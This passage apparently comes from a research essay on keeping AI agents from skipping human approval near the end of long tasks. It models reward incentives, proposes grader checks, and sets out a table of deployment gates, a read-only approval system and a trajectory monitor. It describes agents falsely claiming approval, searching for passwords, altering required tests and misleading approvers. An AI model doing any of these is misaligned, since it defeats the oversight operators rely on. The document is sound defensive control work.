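With $a = 0.1$, $q = 0.97$, $R = 100$ and a bonus of 5 points, the agent does better by asking for approval when 23 or more steps remain, but not when 22 or fewer do. Without the bonus, it would do better by skipping approval at every distance. A bonus that is too small would therefore create a nearness effect where there was none. The bonus would have to be more than $aR$, or 10 points, to favor asking right up to the end.

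A better option is to withhold the reward for finishing from any run with a skipped approval. Suppose the grader catches a skipped approval with probability $v$. The expected rewards are then

$$\text{skip: } (1-v)\,q^d R, \qquad \text{ask: } (1-a)\,q^d R.$$

Asking for approval is better whenever $v > a$, however many steps remain. In this example, the grader would have to catch more than 10% of skipped approvals. The same approach works for a check that only causes delay. With a discount of 0.95 per step, a two-step check is worth doing at every distance from completion if the grader catches more than 9.75% of omissions. Rewarding an agent for a justified stop after a refusal would make asking even more attractive.

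The grader has to check the approval system's record, because an agent can write that it has approval when it doesn't. Shin found that agents document their decisions but ignore the required order, which suggests what can go wrong when training rewards only what the agent writes. Peng and colleagues apply a similar principle when they give a score of zero to any run in which the agent opens data it isn't allowed to see.

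Training may also fail to carry over from one kind of task to another. An agent trained on thousands of releases with an approval at step 37 might learn to ask for approval at that step, but still delete a customer's records without asking.

OpenAI reports that when it improved its long-running model on tests built from real incidents, the model also behaved more safely in use. But those tests came from the same kind of work the model was used for, so the result may not extend to unfamiliar safeguards. A developer should therefore test the trained agent with safeguards that weren't in the training data, and at several distances from the end of the task.

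### Gates for the 40-step release

For the release example, an operator could combine these remedies so that no safeguard depends entirely on the agent remembering it or choosing to follow it. The following arrangement is a proposal, and its times are illustrative.

| Point in the release | What the software does | What happens if something is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2: the agent reads the project rules | Stores the approval rule outside the context window and restores it before deployment | The deployment service still enforces the rule |
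| Step 30: the build is finished | Runs all the required tests and links the results to that exact build | The agent receives the list of failed tests |
| Step 37: approval | Shows the approver the test results and known bugs directly | The request goes to a deputy; after two hours, the agent may stop and report that the release is ready |
| Step 38: deployment | Checks for an approval of that exact build | The agent learns what is missing and whom to ask |
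| Step 39: live check | Tests the home page and a payment | The service restores the previous version |
| Step 40: clean-up | Cancels the temporary password automatically | A person receives an alert |

The deployment service, not the agent, holds the password for the live website. The service runs under a separate account, and the agent can't edit its code or settings. The agent can request a deployment any number of times, but the service never approves one just because the agent has asked repeatedly.

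The approver records approval in a system where the agent can read decisions but not write them. Each approval applies to one build, which the software identifies by a code calculated from the build's contents. If the agent changes even one file afterwards, the code changes and the approval no longer counts. This prevents the agent from getting approval for one build and deploying another.

The software can ask for approval as soon as the tests pass and the staging copy is ready, while the agent is still writing the release notes. This shortens the wait at step 37. It also puts the request at a point where more work remains, which might help if agents are more likely to skip safeguards near completion, though the operator would have to test that.

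Stopping when approval has not been given has to count as an acceptable result. If the operator tells the agent never to stop, or if its performance score counts every unreleased version as a failure, the agent will have an incentive to look for a way around the approval gate. The instructions should state that the agent may stop once a build is finished and awaiting approval.

The last two steps no longer depend on the agent remembering them. The service reports the release as complete only after the live check passes, much as the redesigned laboratory game made players switch off the tracking device before they could finish. The temporary password expires even if the agent has already sent its final message.

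A monitor checks the agent's trajectory for attempts to get around these gates and alerts an engineer who isn't responsible for meeting the release date. Such attempts include searching for passwords, changing a required test or sending the approver a misleading message. A person also reviews the list of required tests periodically, because the gates can't detect a fault that none of the tests cover.

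The arrangement slows releases and takes up the approver's and the engineer's time. It also needs a procedure for emergencies, such as an urgent security repair when both the approver and the deputy are away. A senior engineer could authorise that deployment through the same service, which would record who did so and require a full review the next day.
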